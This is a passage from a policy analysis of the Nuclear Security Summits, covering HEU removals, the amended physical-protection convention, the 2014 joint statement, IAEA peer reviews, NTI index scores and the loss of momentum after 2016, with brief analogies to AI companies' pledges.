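Much of this material would probably have been removed without the summits. The United States began taking back fuel it had supplied in 1996, and the joint programme for returning fuel to Russia dates from 2002. By the end of 2008, according to Tobey, nearly two tonnes of material had gone to secure storage in the two countries. The counts above place Uzbekistan in the summit years, but it had been sending HEU to Russia since 2004, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Partnership Successfully Removes All Remaining HEU From Uzbekistan*.

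The timing also suggests that many projects were already under way. NNSA's *GTRI* (2012) reports 1,380.5 kg removed between the Prague speech and December 2012. Judging by the agency's running totals, more than 1,000 kg of this had been removed by the end of 2010, too soon for pledges made that April to have prompted much of it. The largest part, more than 450 kg, came from Poland in a year-long operation that began before the first summit and was not among the published pledges.

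Still, removals sped up. The earlier programmes took about twelve years to remove their two tonnes, while the 1,616 kg counted by GAO took less than five. The Obama administration had made removals a priority and put more money into them, which it might have done without any summits. But according to Tobey, the summit deadlines also helped unblock projects that needed only a final signature.

Ukraine is the best evidence that a summit could also change a government's mind. It decided to give up its HEU days before its president's trip to the summit, and the last train carrying the material left just in time for the next one. Ukraine had not been an easy case. William Potter and Robert Nurick covered it in a study called *The Hard Cases*, from which the International Panel on Fissile Materials took its estimate of the Kharkiv stock. Belarus, which was not a summit participant, also promised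 to return all its HEU to Russia before the Seoul summit, but it went back on the promise after sending more than 84 kg. This one comparison can't prove much, since Belarus had other quarrels with Washington.

The summits made less difference where the obstacle was technical. NNSA aimed to convert 34 foreign reactors by the end of 2013 but reached only 23, a count that included some reactors that had closed instead. Officials told GAO that political problems and delays in developing low-enriched uranium fuel had slowed the work. Tobey found that conversions fell from 18 in the five years before 2009 to 9 in the next five, although more reactors shut down.

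Some governments refused to give up their material. In August 2010, NNSA gave 29 stocks of material its highest priority for removal. By January 2015 it had removed 18 of them, and more than 1,000 kg remained at the other sites. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in 2016, Naomi Egel asked whether voluntary pledges mainly help "where there is low-hanging fruit ready to be picked". That seems largely true for HEU, though removing the easier material sooner mattered a good deal in Ukraine.

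### Six kilograms in the Netherlands

After the Netherlands converted its research reactors in Delft and Petten, about 6 kg of HEU remained. In 2013 the Dutch authorities decided to keep it in the country's store for spent fuel and nuclear waste, in the province of Zeeland. They considered this the safest, simplest and cheapest solution.

It also meant that the Netherlands, which hosted the 2014 summit, could not join the joint pledge made there by countries free of HEU. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's index, the country fell from 7th in 2012 to 12th in 2014 in the category for quantities of material and number of sites.

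Counting countries has some logic, because a country with no HEU cannot lose any, however careless its next government is. But sending the 6 kg to the United States would only have moved it to another store, and American stores have had their own failures. Tobey recalls that an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through several security barriers at Y-12 in Tennessee, the main American store for HEU. A count of countries would record a shipment from a well-guarded store in Zeeland to Tennessee as a success even if the Tennessee site were easier to rob.

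### Why these pledges were kept

A government that promised to give up its highly enriched uranium had kept its promise once it had none left, and a president could announce this in one sentence. Better guards and stricter rules have no clear end point, and security can weaken again after the announcement. Outsiders could also check the amounts of uranium, and the US Government Accountability Office found that the American programme had overstated its results.

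Foreign funding removed another reason to delay. NNSA spent about $531 million on removals and disposal between April 2009 and December 2013, or roughly $330,000 for each kilogram that GAO accepted. Countries like Ukraine could therefore give up their HEU and get better laboratories.

Above all, the owners had little use left for the material. Once a reactor had closed or switched to LEU, its HEU was mostly something to guard. Governments that still wanted their material kept it. Japan and countries in Europe planned to keep separating plutonium for their nuclear power programmes, and GAO cites an American estimate that the world's civilian plutonium had grown by about 100 tonnes in 15 years. That is about thirty times the highest count of the material removed.

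## Security standards without an enforcer: the amended convention and the 2014 joint statement

Countries that kept their weapons-usable material had to guard it, but governments had never agreed on how well. To raise the standard, the summit organisers pressed governments to ratify the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a treaty that binds its members but lets each decide how much protection is enough. In 2014 they also put forward a joint statement, which is more detailed but has no legal force, and no international body can enforce either document.

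### What the amended convention requires

The original convention, in force since 1987, mainly covered shipments between countries, for which it set fairly exact rules. According to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), escorts must watch the most dangerous material throughout the journey and stay in close contact with forces that could respond to an attack. If the material is stored along the way, only people who have passed a trustworthiness check may have access to it. The convention set no levels of protection for material that stayed inside one country.

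In July 2005 the member states adopted an amendment to fill this gap. Each state must now have a system to protect its civilian nuclear material from theft and its nuclear facilities from sabotage, including a law and an authority to apply it. The state must also follow twelve "fundamental principles". For example, the regulator should be independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy and able to inspect sites and impose penalties. Protection should be stricter for material that is more attractive to thieves, and a thief should have to get through several layers of protection.

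But states only have to apply the principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". The text does not specify how many guards a plutonium store needs, whether they should carry guns, or how large an attack they should be able to repel. Matthew Bunn, quoted by Tobey, objects that the amended convention contains "no particular standards for how secure nuclear material should be". If a state reasonably decides that some material does not need the full system, it need only protect that material in line with "prudent management practice". This exemption is meant for material of little use to a thief, but the phrase is uncomfortably close to the "prudent businessmen" on whom the American authorities relied in 1955. The convention does not cover military material, and its preamble merely records an understanding that such material receives "stringent physical protection".

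The convention is much firmer about crime. Each member must make theft, smuggling and sabotage punishable under its own law. It must either extradite a suspect found on its territory or pass the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". So the convention sets exact duties for shipments and fugitives, where one country depends on another, but leaves each state to decide how to guard its own buildings.

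Members can't easily find out what the others have decided, either. They must tell the IAEA which laws they have passed to carry out the convention, but *The Nuclear Security Implementation Initiative* (Herbach, 2014) reports that very few had done so by 2014. Members don't have to share anything that would endanger their security. One member can take another to arbitration or the International Court of Justice over a dispute, unless the other opted out when it joined.

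### Eleven years to 102 ratifications

The amendment could take effect only when two-thirds of the convention's members had ratified it, and the number required rose by two for every three countries that joined the original convention. Ratifying also required domestic changes, such as setting up an authority and writing the new crimes into national law, and a country with little nuclear material had no great reason to hurry. By the spring of 2016 the convention had 152 members, so the amendment needed 102 ratifications. Nicaragua supplied the 102nd on 8 April, a week after the final summit, and the amendment took effect on 8 May.

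Ratification, like giving up HEU, was an easy pledge to announce and check. According to Cann and colleagues, only 18 of the participants had ratified before the first summit, and 26 more later acted on pledges to ratify. The first 18 took a little under five years and the next 26 a little under six, so the rate rose only from just under four a year to about four and a half. But the keenest countries had presumably ratified first, so the rate might well have fallen without the summits.

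Even if all 53 participants had ratified, almost half of the 102 ratifications needed would have had to come from elsewhere. NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016) credits summit countries with seeking out the remaining ratifications before the last meeting. Nicaragua's ratification only just met the threshold, so the amendment would have taken effect later if even one of the 26 had held back. Tobey thinks the organisers could have done more with the format by getting participants to promise to apply the amendment before it entered into force.

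### The 2014 joint statement

The three summit hosts, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States, announced the joint statement in The Hague on 25 March 2014. Thirty-five of the 53 participants signed it. They committed themselves to:

- subscribe to the IAEA's basic principles of nuclear security;
- "meet the intent of" the IAEA's more detailed recommendations, through national regulations and other measures;
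- keep improving their security by assessing it themselves, hosting peer reviews "periodically" and acting on the results;
- ensure that the managers and staff responsible for nuclear security are "demonstrably competent".

The joint statement then listed optional actions, such as lending experts to the IAEA or giving it money. The signatories said they intended to take one or more of these, so taking one was enough.

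The second commitment contains most of the detail. The IAEA recommendations cover, among other things, how to define the threat a site must withstand, how to check staff, and how to account for material. Until then, governments had been free to ignore them. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, called them the "closest thing we have to international standards". Cann and colleagues explain that the recommendations could acquire legal force when a government that has promised to meet them writes them into its national rules, which the companies that run nuclear plants must obey.

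Whether this happens depends on how a government interprets "meet the intent". Herbach, a lecturer in international law at Utrecht University, points out that each government decides how much to change its rules and that nobody monitors the result. A government could therefore take a few modest steps and say it has kept its promise.

Six countries, for example, still had no armed guards at their nuclear facilities after the last summit: Argentina, Brazil, the Netherlands, Slovakia, Spain and Sweden (Malin and Roth, *A New Era for Nuclear Security*, 2016). The Netherlands, Spain and Sweden had signed the joint statement, and the Netherlands had sponsored it. Belgium, another signatory, moved to post armed guards only after the Paris attacks of November 2015. These governments may have believed that their other defences met the intent of the recommendations, and the wording makes it hard to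 contradict them.

The fourth commitment could have been more specific. Herbach suggested that a state might require plants to employ certified security staff as a condition of their licence. The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), a training organisation, already offered such certificates. Holgate (2025) writes in *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* that the certificates remain popular, but that it is unclear how far national regulations require them. Holgate adds that the idea of demonstrable competence "seems to have disappeared entirely" from discussions of nuclear security.

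### Opening the statement to every country

A promise made at a summit can easily lapse once the meetings stop, so in October 2014 the Netherlands asked the IAEA to circulate the joint statement to all its members. The IAEA issued it as Information Circular 869 (INFCIRC/869), and any member could now subscribe by sending a letter. The circular kept the statement available after the summits ended, but it did not make the statement binding or give the IAEA any power to check on subscribers.

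Jordan was the first to join in this way, in November 2015, according to the White House's *Update on Joint Statement on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation*. China and India followed in 2016 and were the most important additions because both have nuclear weapons. Malin and Roth thought that by signing, the two countries showed a degree of openness they had not shown before. But the IAEA recommendations are written for civilian material, so neither country promised anything about its weapons stocks. Russia and Pakistan refused to sign.

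Switzerland joined in February 2020, bringing the total to 39 subscribers, according to a later addition to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2014). Some lists are shorter. WINS's *Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation* names 36 because it leaves out Jordan, China and India, whose letters the IAEA published as separate circulars. Holgate found that, as of June 2025, no country had joined for five years. All 39 subscribers had taken part in the summits, so no other country has joined yet, although the statement was opened to the rest of the world.

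### How a peer review mission works

Of the commitments in the joint statement, hosting peer reviews is the easiest for outsiders to check. The IAEA has offered these reviews since 1995 through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS).

The IAEA can send a mission only if a government invites it, and the government chooses what the visitors will review. The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service* describes five modules: the national system of laws and oversight, a nuclear facility, transport, radioactive sources, and computer security. A preparatory visit of two to five days comes first. The mission itself lasts ten days to two weeks, according to the IAEA, and the team has a leader and at least three other experts. The team talks to officials, studies the country's rules and usually visits sites, then compares its findings with the treaties and the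 IAEA's guidance.

At the end, the team gives the government a "strictly confidential" report that lists recommendations, suggestions, and good practices that other countries might copy. The government decides what to do about them. It can invite a second team some years later to check whether it has fixed the problems. Herbach reads the promise to host reviews "periodically" and act on them as a promise to invite this second team.

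The public learns very little from these missions. After one to the United States, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that nine people had spent 11 days there and visited a research facility at Sandia, and it listed the host agencies and the subjects reviewed. A report on Zimbabwe gave the team leader's name, the team's nationalities and the ministries it met, but neither account describes a weakness.

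Even so, a mission can reassure other governments. A state can invite a few independent foreign specialists to examine its defences and bind them to secrecy, so that what they see doesn't become public. NTI's *Joint Statement on “Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation” (INFCIRC/869) Guide for Implementation* suggests going further by publishing a summary of the main findings, with sensitive details removed, and then regular updates on what the government has done about them.

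Without such a summary, other countries know that experts came but not what they thought. An IPPAS team visited the Netherlands in 2012, for instance, and four years later the country still had no armed guards at its nuclear facilities. The team may have objected to the lack of guards, or it may have thought the other defences good enough, but outsiders can't tell which from the announcement of a visit. A government can also steer a mission away from its worst sites, or ignore the advice and never invite anyone back.

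There are also too few missions. By the last summit, 20 states had hosted or invited peer reviews, either through the IAEA or from other countries, and 12 countries, including China, announced plans for IPPAS missions. The IAEA carried out five or six a year before the pandemic, but only three in 2024. At that rate it would take 13 years to visit each of the 39 subscribers once, even if no mission went anywhere else. One of the 2024 missions went to Rwanda, which is not a subscriber. The Stanley Foundation's *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (2016) recommended linking the missions to national authorities' checks that plants comply with their licences. That seems sensible, since a national inspector can return every year and can order a plant to make changes.

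### A vague duty or a more exact promise

The joint statement had 35 signatures on the day it was announced, while the amendment took almost eleven years to enter into force. The statement also committed its signatories to hosting reviews by foreign experts, which the amended convention does not require, so a signatory that never hosts one has clearly broken its promise.

The convention has lasted better than the joint statement. By April 2025 it had at least 127 members under the amended terms and was still growing slowly, with five new ratifications in two years. One came from South Africa, which had often been sceptical of stronger nuclear security and still holds civilian HEU. Members held their first review conference in March 2022, and another is due in 2027. The joint statement has had no such meetings since the summits ended.

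Herbach argued in 2014 that only binding agreements create obligations for which states can be held to account. He worried that governments might treat the joint statement as a substitute, since eight of its signatories had not yet ratified the amendment. His argument is right in law but somewhat optimistic about practice. A state that neglects its duties under the convention is unlikely to suffer for it, and when the duty is only to do what is "appropriate", it is hard even to show neglect. Binding law has helped here mainly by keeping governments meeting and legislating after their leaders lose interest.

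The two agreements are most useful together. The convention requires a state to have a regulator with inspectors and the power to punish, and the IAEA recommendations set out what that regulator should demand. Plant operators then face rules that are both exact and binding, although no treaty contains them. This works only if the government wants a strict regulator and the recommendations stay strict. The IAEA is now revising its main recommendations on physical protection, and Holgate does not know whether the new version will be stronger or weaker. She reports that countries that have long resisted the agency's role in nuclear security are becoming more aggressive.

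## What evaluations of the summits found

The summits had no formal way to check whether governments kept their promises, or whether doing so made nuclear material safer. Two American research groups, a team at Harvard, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the White House each tried to judge the results. By the spring of 2016, their findings looked hard to reconcile. Governments had kept most of their pledges, but their rules for protecting the material had stopped improving, and the risk of nuclear terrorism might have grown.

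### Counting kept pledges

The two research groups, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, started from the national pledges that the White House published after the first summit. Cann and colleagues searched public sources for evidence that each country had done what it promised, and judged about 80% of the pledges complete by February 2012. In their final report, in 2016, they wrote that countries had fulfilled more than 90% of them by the Seoul summit in March 2012. They don't explain the difference, but some governments probably finished or announced their projects in the last weeks before the summit.

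These are high rates for voluntary promises, but they cover only checkable ones. The researchers did not score the communiqué or the work plan because the wording was too vague. The published pledges came from 30 of the 47 countries at the first summit, so the rates do not cover the other 17. A simple count also gives hosting a conference the same weight as giving up a country's last HEU.

The country profiles in the 2016 report draw mainly on governments' own progress reports. They cover April 2010 to January 2016 and exclude anything completed before the summits began. They describe what countries did without evaluating it. Belgium's profile, for example, lists new laws, a peer review mission and an updated definition of the attacks its plants must withstand, but leaves out that these plants had long operated without armed guards.

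After the last summit, the White House did its own count and found that countries had made more than 260 national pledges at the first three summits and had carried out more than three-quarters of them. Its fact sheet doesn't list the pledges or explain what counted as carrying one out, and the host was evaluating its own project. The rate is lower than the 90% for 2010, but governments didn't necessarily become less reliable, since several of the 2010 pledges described work that was already finished, and later ones may have been harder.

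The White House also counted nearly 90 new national pledges in 2016, while Tobey counted about 12. By the White House's figures, the three earlier summits averaged 87 pledges each (260 in total), so there was no drop at the last one. The apparent collapse may therefore reflect differences in counting more than fatigue among governments.

### Scoring the rules

NTI published its index in 2012, 2014 and 2016, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company that specialises in country rankings. As NTI (2014) explains, the index scores every country with at least 1 kg of weapons-usable material from 0 to 100. The score combines five categories:

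- the amount of material and the number of sites;
- security and control measures, such as physical protection, accounting and checks on staff;
- support for international agreements;
- national laws and an independent regulator;
- political risks, such as corruption and unrest.

The 2014 edition divides these into 19 indicators and 56 smaller questions. Many are yes-or-no questions. A country gets a point, for instance, if it has named an authority to carry out the convention on physical protection. An international panel of experts advised on how to weight each part. Countries with less than 1 kg get scores only in the last three categories.

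Yes-or-no questions leave little room for opinion, so a second team should reach similar scores. But the researchers could not inspect sites and mostly scored what a country's regulations require. Israel and North Korea publish no such regulations. Where the armed forces guarded the material, the researchers sometimes had to rely on an indirect measure, such as how sophisticated the country's military was.

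NTI changed some of the questions for the second edition and rescored the 2012 results to match, so readers could compare the two years. It also invited governments to check the data, and in 2016, 25 of 47 did so. Even so, NTI (2016) had to correct several errors that had affected countries' scores in the version it released that January.

| NTI index | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with at least 1 kg of weapons-usable material | 32 | 25 | 24 |
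| Countries that gave up their material since the previous edition | – | 7 | 1 |
| Countries that improved their security and control measures since the previous edition | – | 8 | none |

The 2014 results were encouraging. Belgium, Canada and Japan gained the most points, and NTI attributed twelve improvements in eight countries directly to summit pledges. Two years later, NTI found no improvement in any of the areas it used to measure protection: security at sites, accounting, defences against insiders, transport, and the response to an attack. Only Uzbekistan had given up its material. Stocks had grown in India, Japan, the Netherlands, North Korea, Pakistan and Britain, according to *Index Highlights 'Vulnerable Nations' For Nuclear Security* (Dalton, 2016).

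The 2016 edition also covered cyber attacks for the first time. NTI's *Global Action on Cybersecurity at Nuclear Facilities* reports that 20 of the 47 countries with weapons-usable material, or with facilities where sabotage could create a serious hazard, lacked even basic cybersecurity requirements. This shows how a country could keep all its earlier pledges and still be unprepared for a newer kind of attack. It isn't evidence of a decline, since nobody had scored cybersecurity before.

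### Comparing security with the threat

The Harvard team asked whether the defences would stop the thieves they were likely to face. In *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016) say they would have liked to measure the share of sites whose defences can withstand the full range of plausible attacks, as shown by realistic tests or a thorough independent review. No outsider can calculate this because governments keep the details secret, so the team made qualitative judgements in six areas, including the strength of governments' commitments, security on the ground and the removal of material.

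In an earlier Harvard survey, experts from 18 countries all said that their governments required plants to defend against a defined level of attack. Bunn and colleagues also cite GAO figures on visits by American specialists to 43 sites around the world between April 2009 and March 2015. When the specialists first inspected them, 11 of the sites fell short of the IAEA's guidelines, and six of those 11 held enough material to need the strictest category of protection.

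Bunn and colleagues thought security had improved a good deal between 2009 and 2013. In countries without nuclear weapons, every site with enough high-quality HEU for the simplest kind of bomb had either given it up or become significantly more secure. After 2013 the improvements became smaller and rarer, partly because governments had already taken many of the easier steps.

The threat had also changed. In January 2014 the US director of national intelligence did not list the Islamic State as a terrorist threat in his testimony to the Senate, but within months the group had seized large parts of Syria and Iraq. Bunn and colleagues concluded that the overall risk of nuclear terrorism "may be higher than it was two years ago". They were right to word this cautiously, since they knew of no public evidence that the group had a nuclear weapons programme. The most worrying sign was that one of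 its operatives had closely watched a senior official from a Belgian site with large stocks of HEU.

Theft counts are a poor measure of current security, because there are few known cases and seized material may have been stolen years earlier. The HEU that police seized in Moldova in 2011 closely resembled material found in Bulgaria in 1999 and in Paris in 2001. Bunn and colleagues suspect that it all came from one stash that smugglers had held since the 1990s.

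The evaluations can all be right because they measured different things. A government that opens a promised training centre has kept its pledge, but it earns no points for protection on the NTI index unless it also changes its rules. If it tightens those rules, its score can rise before guards change how they work. Even if the guards improve, the risk can still rise if terrorists gain money, territory and recruits faster than security improves.

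The evaluators also had a stake in the summits. Bunn had helped to devise the four-year goal, and Tobey, a co-author of the Harvard report, had run some of the American programmes. NTI's co-chairman, Sam Nunn, was one of the two senators behind the Nunn-Lugar programme. All of them wanted governments to keep going and had some reason to stress the unfinished work, just as the White House had reason to stress success. But the slowdown also appears in the number of countries giving up their material, which doesn't depend on the evaluators' judgement.

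### Good rules and poor security

The protesters' break-in at Y-12 in July 2012 is the clearest example of the gap between policy and practice. Before the break-in, according to Bunn and colleagues, security managers at the US Department of Energy's headquarters would have named Y-12 as one of the department's most secure sites. So even people with access to the secret assessments did not know how weak its security was.

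NTI gave the United States 98 points out of 100 for security and control measures in 2012, the highest score of any country. It gave the United States the same score in 2014, after the break-in, because the break-in had not changed the rules. The 2014 report did mention the incident, as a warning against taking security for granted.

South Africa had a more violent warning in 2007, when armed attackers broke into Pelindaba, a nuclear site that holds hundreds of kilograms of HEU from the country's abandoned weapons programme. Tobey writes that the government at first dismissed the incident but later strengthened the site's security. Roger Johnston, an expert at the US Department of Energy, said officials who had thought the problem through would have been "sweating bullets".

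The attack came before the summits, so it isn't evidence that they failed. In 2014, NTI gave South Africa full marks for its laws and its regulator but only 64 for security and control measures. The index can therefore reveal some weaknesses in protection, if they appear in the regulations. South Africa also did not join the 2014 joint statement.

Belgium gained more points for security and control measures than any other country in the 2014 index, rising from 56 to 73 after it passed new laws. That March it signed the joint statement in The Hague. In August somebody working at the Doel nuclear power station opened a locked valve, drained the oil from a turbine and made the valve look closed. The loss of oil destroyed the turbine. Nobody was in danger from radiation, but the damage and the lost electricity cost $100 million to $200 million. By early 2016, the Belgian authorities had not identified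 the culprit.

Investigators looking into the sabotage found that a contractor with access to the most sensitive parts of the plant had left in 2012 to fight for terrorists in Syria. He had passed a security check, and his family said he was radicalised afterwards. In December 2014 the Belgian regulator ordered more cameras and tighter access controls, and forbade anyone to be alone in certain areas. NTI's finding of no improvement between 2014 and 2016 doesn't reflect these measures, probably because a country gains no points for tightening a rule on insiders that it already has.

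Even after the sabotage, Belgium did not post armed guards until the Paris attacks a year later. By then it had signed the joint statement, hosted a peer review mission and ratified the amended convention, but none of these steps had led it to take a precaution that most countries with weapons-usable material already required. American nuclear security had also improved mainly after shocks, and the summits do not seem to have changed that pattern in Belgium.

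### The material the pledges left out

Few of the pledges applied to the 83% of weapons-usable material in military programmes, which the amended convention and the IAEA's recommendations also do not cover. One exception was the agreement between Russia and the United States to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium. Cann and colleagues found that countries had kept 90% of their pledges, but most of those pledges concerned the other 17% of the material or no material at all.

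Much military material is outside warheads. In NTI's 2014 breakdown, warheads, including retired ones, held only 23% of the world total. Another 43% was in other government hands and potentially available for military use, for example in bulk, in weapon parts or in research. Governments had declared another 11% as surplus and set aside 7% for naval reactors. Bunn and colleagues regard sites that handle material in bulk as one of the highest risks, because an insider there can take a little at a time.

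Soldiers don't always guard it, either. In the United States, some of it belongs to the Department of Energy, which pays civilian contractors to protect it. The intruders at Y-12 broke into the kind of site that the amended convention does not cover.

Tobey argues that the gap is smaller than it looks. Officials responsible for military stocks helped write the IAEA's recommendations, and he doubts that they ignored this advice at home. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 also covers military material. Cann and colleagues report that the United States drew on the IAEA's recommendations in its rules for securing military stocks, and that it published those rules. So a government can disclose something about its military security without helping thieves. But the United States chose to publish its rules, and other nuclear-armed states could keep theirs secret.

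### How much to credit to the summits

A high rate of kept pledges is weak evidence that the summits changed anything, because governments chose their own pledges. A cautious government could promise what it already planned to do and keep every pledge, while one that promised something difficult risked failing publicly. The same problem arises when outsiders score AI companies on their promises.

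Many of the projects were also under way before anyone planned a summit. But *Global Nuclear Security Progress Stalled* (Tabirian, 2016) reports figures from Nunn that seem to show the summits helped. The number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 52 in 1992 to 35 at the start of 2010, and nine more gave it up during the summit years. That is about one country a year before 2010 and one and a half a year afterwards.

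The dates in NTI's 2014 report make the difference look less impressive. Six countries and Taiwan gave up their material from 2007 to 2009, just before the summits, or about 2.3 a year. Ten countries did so from 2010 to 2013, the first four years of the summits, or 2.5 a year. Two of the ten, Chile and Turkey, had finished before the first summit met. The summits may still have helped keep up the pace if the easiest cases had gone first.

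A better test would compare the participants with similar countries that did not take part. But the White House had invited nearly every country that mattered, so almost none were left for a control group. Of the 32 countries with at least 1 kg of material in the 2012 index, only Austria, Belarus, Iran, North Korea and Uzbekistan never took part in a summit.

By 2014, one of these five countries and six of the 27 participants had given up their material, nearly the same proportion of each group. Among the countries that still had material, overall scores rose by an average of 2.5 points for nonparticipants and 1.7 for participants. The next country to give up its material was Uzbekistan, another nonparticipant.

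Five countries are far too few to prove that the summits made no difference, especially when two of them are Iran and North Korea. Countries outside the summits also benefited from participants' work. Britain, for example, supported the removal of HEU from Uzbekistan, which Cann and colleagues list among Britain's achievements. If the summits encouraged such help, they also improved security in countries that didn't take part, and comparing them with participants would miss that effect.

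The summits' defenders credit them with speeding up this work, though not with starting all of it. Tobey argues that the deadlines got stalled projects moving again, and Cann and colleagues write that the summits "accelerated" goals governments had long held. The White House went slightly further, saying that the progress "would almost certainly not all have transpired" without pressure from the top.

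The pace of ratification in the last weeks before the amended convention took effect supports the defenders. According to Bunn and colleagues, 93 states had ratified the amendment by mid-March 2016. Twenty of them had ratified since the four-year effort ended, a rate of less than one a month. The last nine ratifications needed for it to take effect came by 8 April, just after the final summit. Pakistan's National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons, had approved ratification that February after American diplomats pushed for it.

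Nine ratifications in less than a month are hard to explain without the summit, though some of the nine would no doubt have ratified later in the year. Speed matters in itself, because removing HEU from a reactor two years early means nobody can steal it from there during those two years.

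## Russia's withdrawal and nuclear security after the last summit

Russia was the only one of the 53 summit countries to stay away from the last meeting, in Washington in 2016. American programmes had been helping to secure its nuclear stocks, the largest in the world, since the 1990s.

### How the partnership ended

Tobey recounts that before the summits began, George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin agreed at Bratislava in 2005 to speed up nuclear security work at Russian storage sites and finish it in 2008. From 2009, the two governments discussed nuclear energy and security through a joint working group.

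Russia seized Crimea in March 2014. Malin and Roth report that the working group stopped meeting that year, and according to Bunn and colleagues, Russia cut off most security cooperation with the United States at the end of the year. Tobey writes that Russian sites still faced budget cuts, corruption and organised crime, which might tempt an insider to steal. American specialists could now do little about these problems. Malin and Roth wanted the two countries to cooperate again as equals who both supplied ideas and money, no longer as donor and recipient.

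The Russian foreign ministry explained Russia's absence from the 2016 summit by complaining that the organisers suppressed dissent about how to run the meeting, and that their interference in the work of bodies such as the IAEA was "unacceptable". It also considered the summits' political agenda "exhausted".

The complaint about interference had some substance. The organisers were preparing action plans for international bodies, and the White House had never invited many of those bodies' members to a summit. Holgate recalls that many diplomats feared from the start that the summits would compete with existing institutions. But Russia had attended three summits run in much the same way, including the one in The Hague in the month it seized Crimea. By 2016 its relations with Washington were far worse. Tobey thinks the sanctions and recriminations over Crimea, eastern Ukraine and Syria very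 likely made the Kremlin unwilling to support an American project.

### Five action plans and a contact group

At the last summit, leaders agreed on action plans for five international bodies that were to continue the work. Tobey counts 137 commitments in the plans, all voluntary. The table compares Brookings' summary of the plans with what Holgate and NTI have since reported about each body.

| Body | What leaders wanted in 2016 | Later record |
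|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Fuller implementation of Resolution 1540 and the convention on nuclear terrorism | The Security Council extended the resolution to 2032, but progress is slow and disputes among the permanent members hamper its experts |
| IAEA | Ministerial conferences and more coordination between states and international bodies | The conferences continue, but the fund that pays for most of its security work is shrinking |
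| Interpol | More sharing of information about nuclear smugglers, and more training | It trains police in nuclear forensics and issues notices about smugglers |
| Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism | More exercises and technical training | It paused after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 |
| Global Partnership, a group that funds work against weapons of mass destruction | Broader aid, matched to countries' requests | It has shifted its focus to chemical and biological threats |

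The United States and Russia founded the Global Initiative in 2006 and led it together. The initiative kept one channel open after the boycott, but joint leadership became impossible once Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It had 89 members by then. The United States and Romania set up a replacement, and NTI (2026) counts 63 of the countries in its index as members. Russia, China and India are not members.

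Even if every organization had fully carried out its plan, the effect would have been modest. Malin and Roth noted in 2016 that the plans gave the IAEA no authority to compel states to act and did not change the Global Initiative or the Global Partnership.

Forty countries also formed a Nuclear Security Contact Group, in which senior officials would meet every year to check on earlier pledges and agree on what to do next. Any country could join, including those that had never attended a summit. Tobey thought in 2016 that the group might become one of the summits' most important lasting achievements if American diplomats gave it sustained attention. By the IAEA's 2020 conference, it was struggling to find new leadership, according to *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security* (Roth 2024). *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase 2026) explains that the group went dormant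 during the pandemic after failing to keep senior officials engaged. India had also promised to host a 2018 summit on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction but never did.

Most of the joint pledges that countries had turned into IAEA circulars are dormant too. Neakrase names three, on insider threats, transport and highly enriched uranium, that still lead to meetings and practical cooperation. Belgium and the United States revised the pledge on insider threats in 2024, but Roth points out that the new version still does not commit countries to any specific measure.

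The companies' promises have lasted no better. Holgate wrote in 2025 that the pledges from the industry summits "appear forgotten" and that some companies now propose to fuel new reactors with weapons-usable material. This is discouraging for AI because private companies have made most of the promises to protect model weights.

### Ministers in Vienna

The IAEA's nuclear security conferences were the closest replacement for the summits, though ministers attended instead of presidents. Attendance grew at first, from 34 ministers in 2013 to 47 in 2016 and a record 53 in 2020, by Roth's count. But governments made fewer and weaker commitments there than at the summits, so attendance was a poor guide to what the conferences achieved.

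Fewer ministers attended the IAEA's conference in 2024, and for the first time in at least a decade the United States did not send a cabinet-level official. Also for the first time, the conference ended without an agreed declaration. Diplomats told Roth that Iran had objected to wording about gender diversity and that every other country was ready to accept the text. The White House could exclude Iran from the summits, but the IAEA has to admit all its members, and any one of them can block a consensus.

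Australia and Kazakhstan, which chaired the conference, then issued their own statement, which more than 70 countries supported. It covered attacks on civilian nuclear facilities, which earlier declarations had not. Two smaller groups, each of at least 25 countries, made joint statements about security and nuclear energy. Countries can therefore still use joint pledges to get around a veto. Such pledges are less effective at producing action when no leader has to announce something. Holgate writes that attempts to bring the summits' "culture of deliverables" to these meetings have failed. The next conference is due in 2028.

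### Money, reactors and stocks

Some of the decline began before the summits ended. A few weeks before the last one, Obama asked Congress for 24% less money for nuclear security cooperation than it had provided the year before. His administration argued that cuts were inevitable because many projects were complete and the work in Russia had stopped. Tobey replied that as late as 2013 the administration had expected to spend almost twice as much as it eventually requested for the same budget year. Part of the gap may be money meant for Russia, since the 2013 plans were made before the break with Moscow. But Tobey also saw useful work that wasn't being done, as 74 civilian research reactors still ran on HEU. The pace of reactor conversions had halved between 2009 and 2014, mostly while leaders were meeting regularly, so the end of the summits can't explain that drop.

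Since 2016, American budgets have fallen much further. In 2025, Holgate said they were in a "nosedive" as the Trump administration cut programmes and staff. Most other donors were also reducing their funding, and one former summit host had openly said it was no longer focusing on nuclear security.

World stocks of HEU have fallen since 2016, while stocks of separated plutonium have grown. In 2016 Tobey cited estimates of 1,366 tonnes of HEU and 507 tonnes of separated plutonium. IPFM's estimates for the start of 2025 are about 126 tonnes lower for HEU and 63 tonnes higher for plutonium. Some of the difference may come from revised estimates, but 63 tonnes of plutonium is nearly 8,000 significant quantities. This growth doesn't break any summit promise, because the participants never agreed, even in principle, to stop it.

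### The index after 2016

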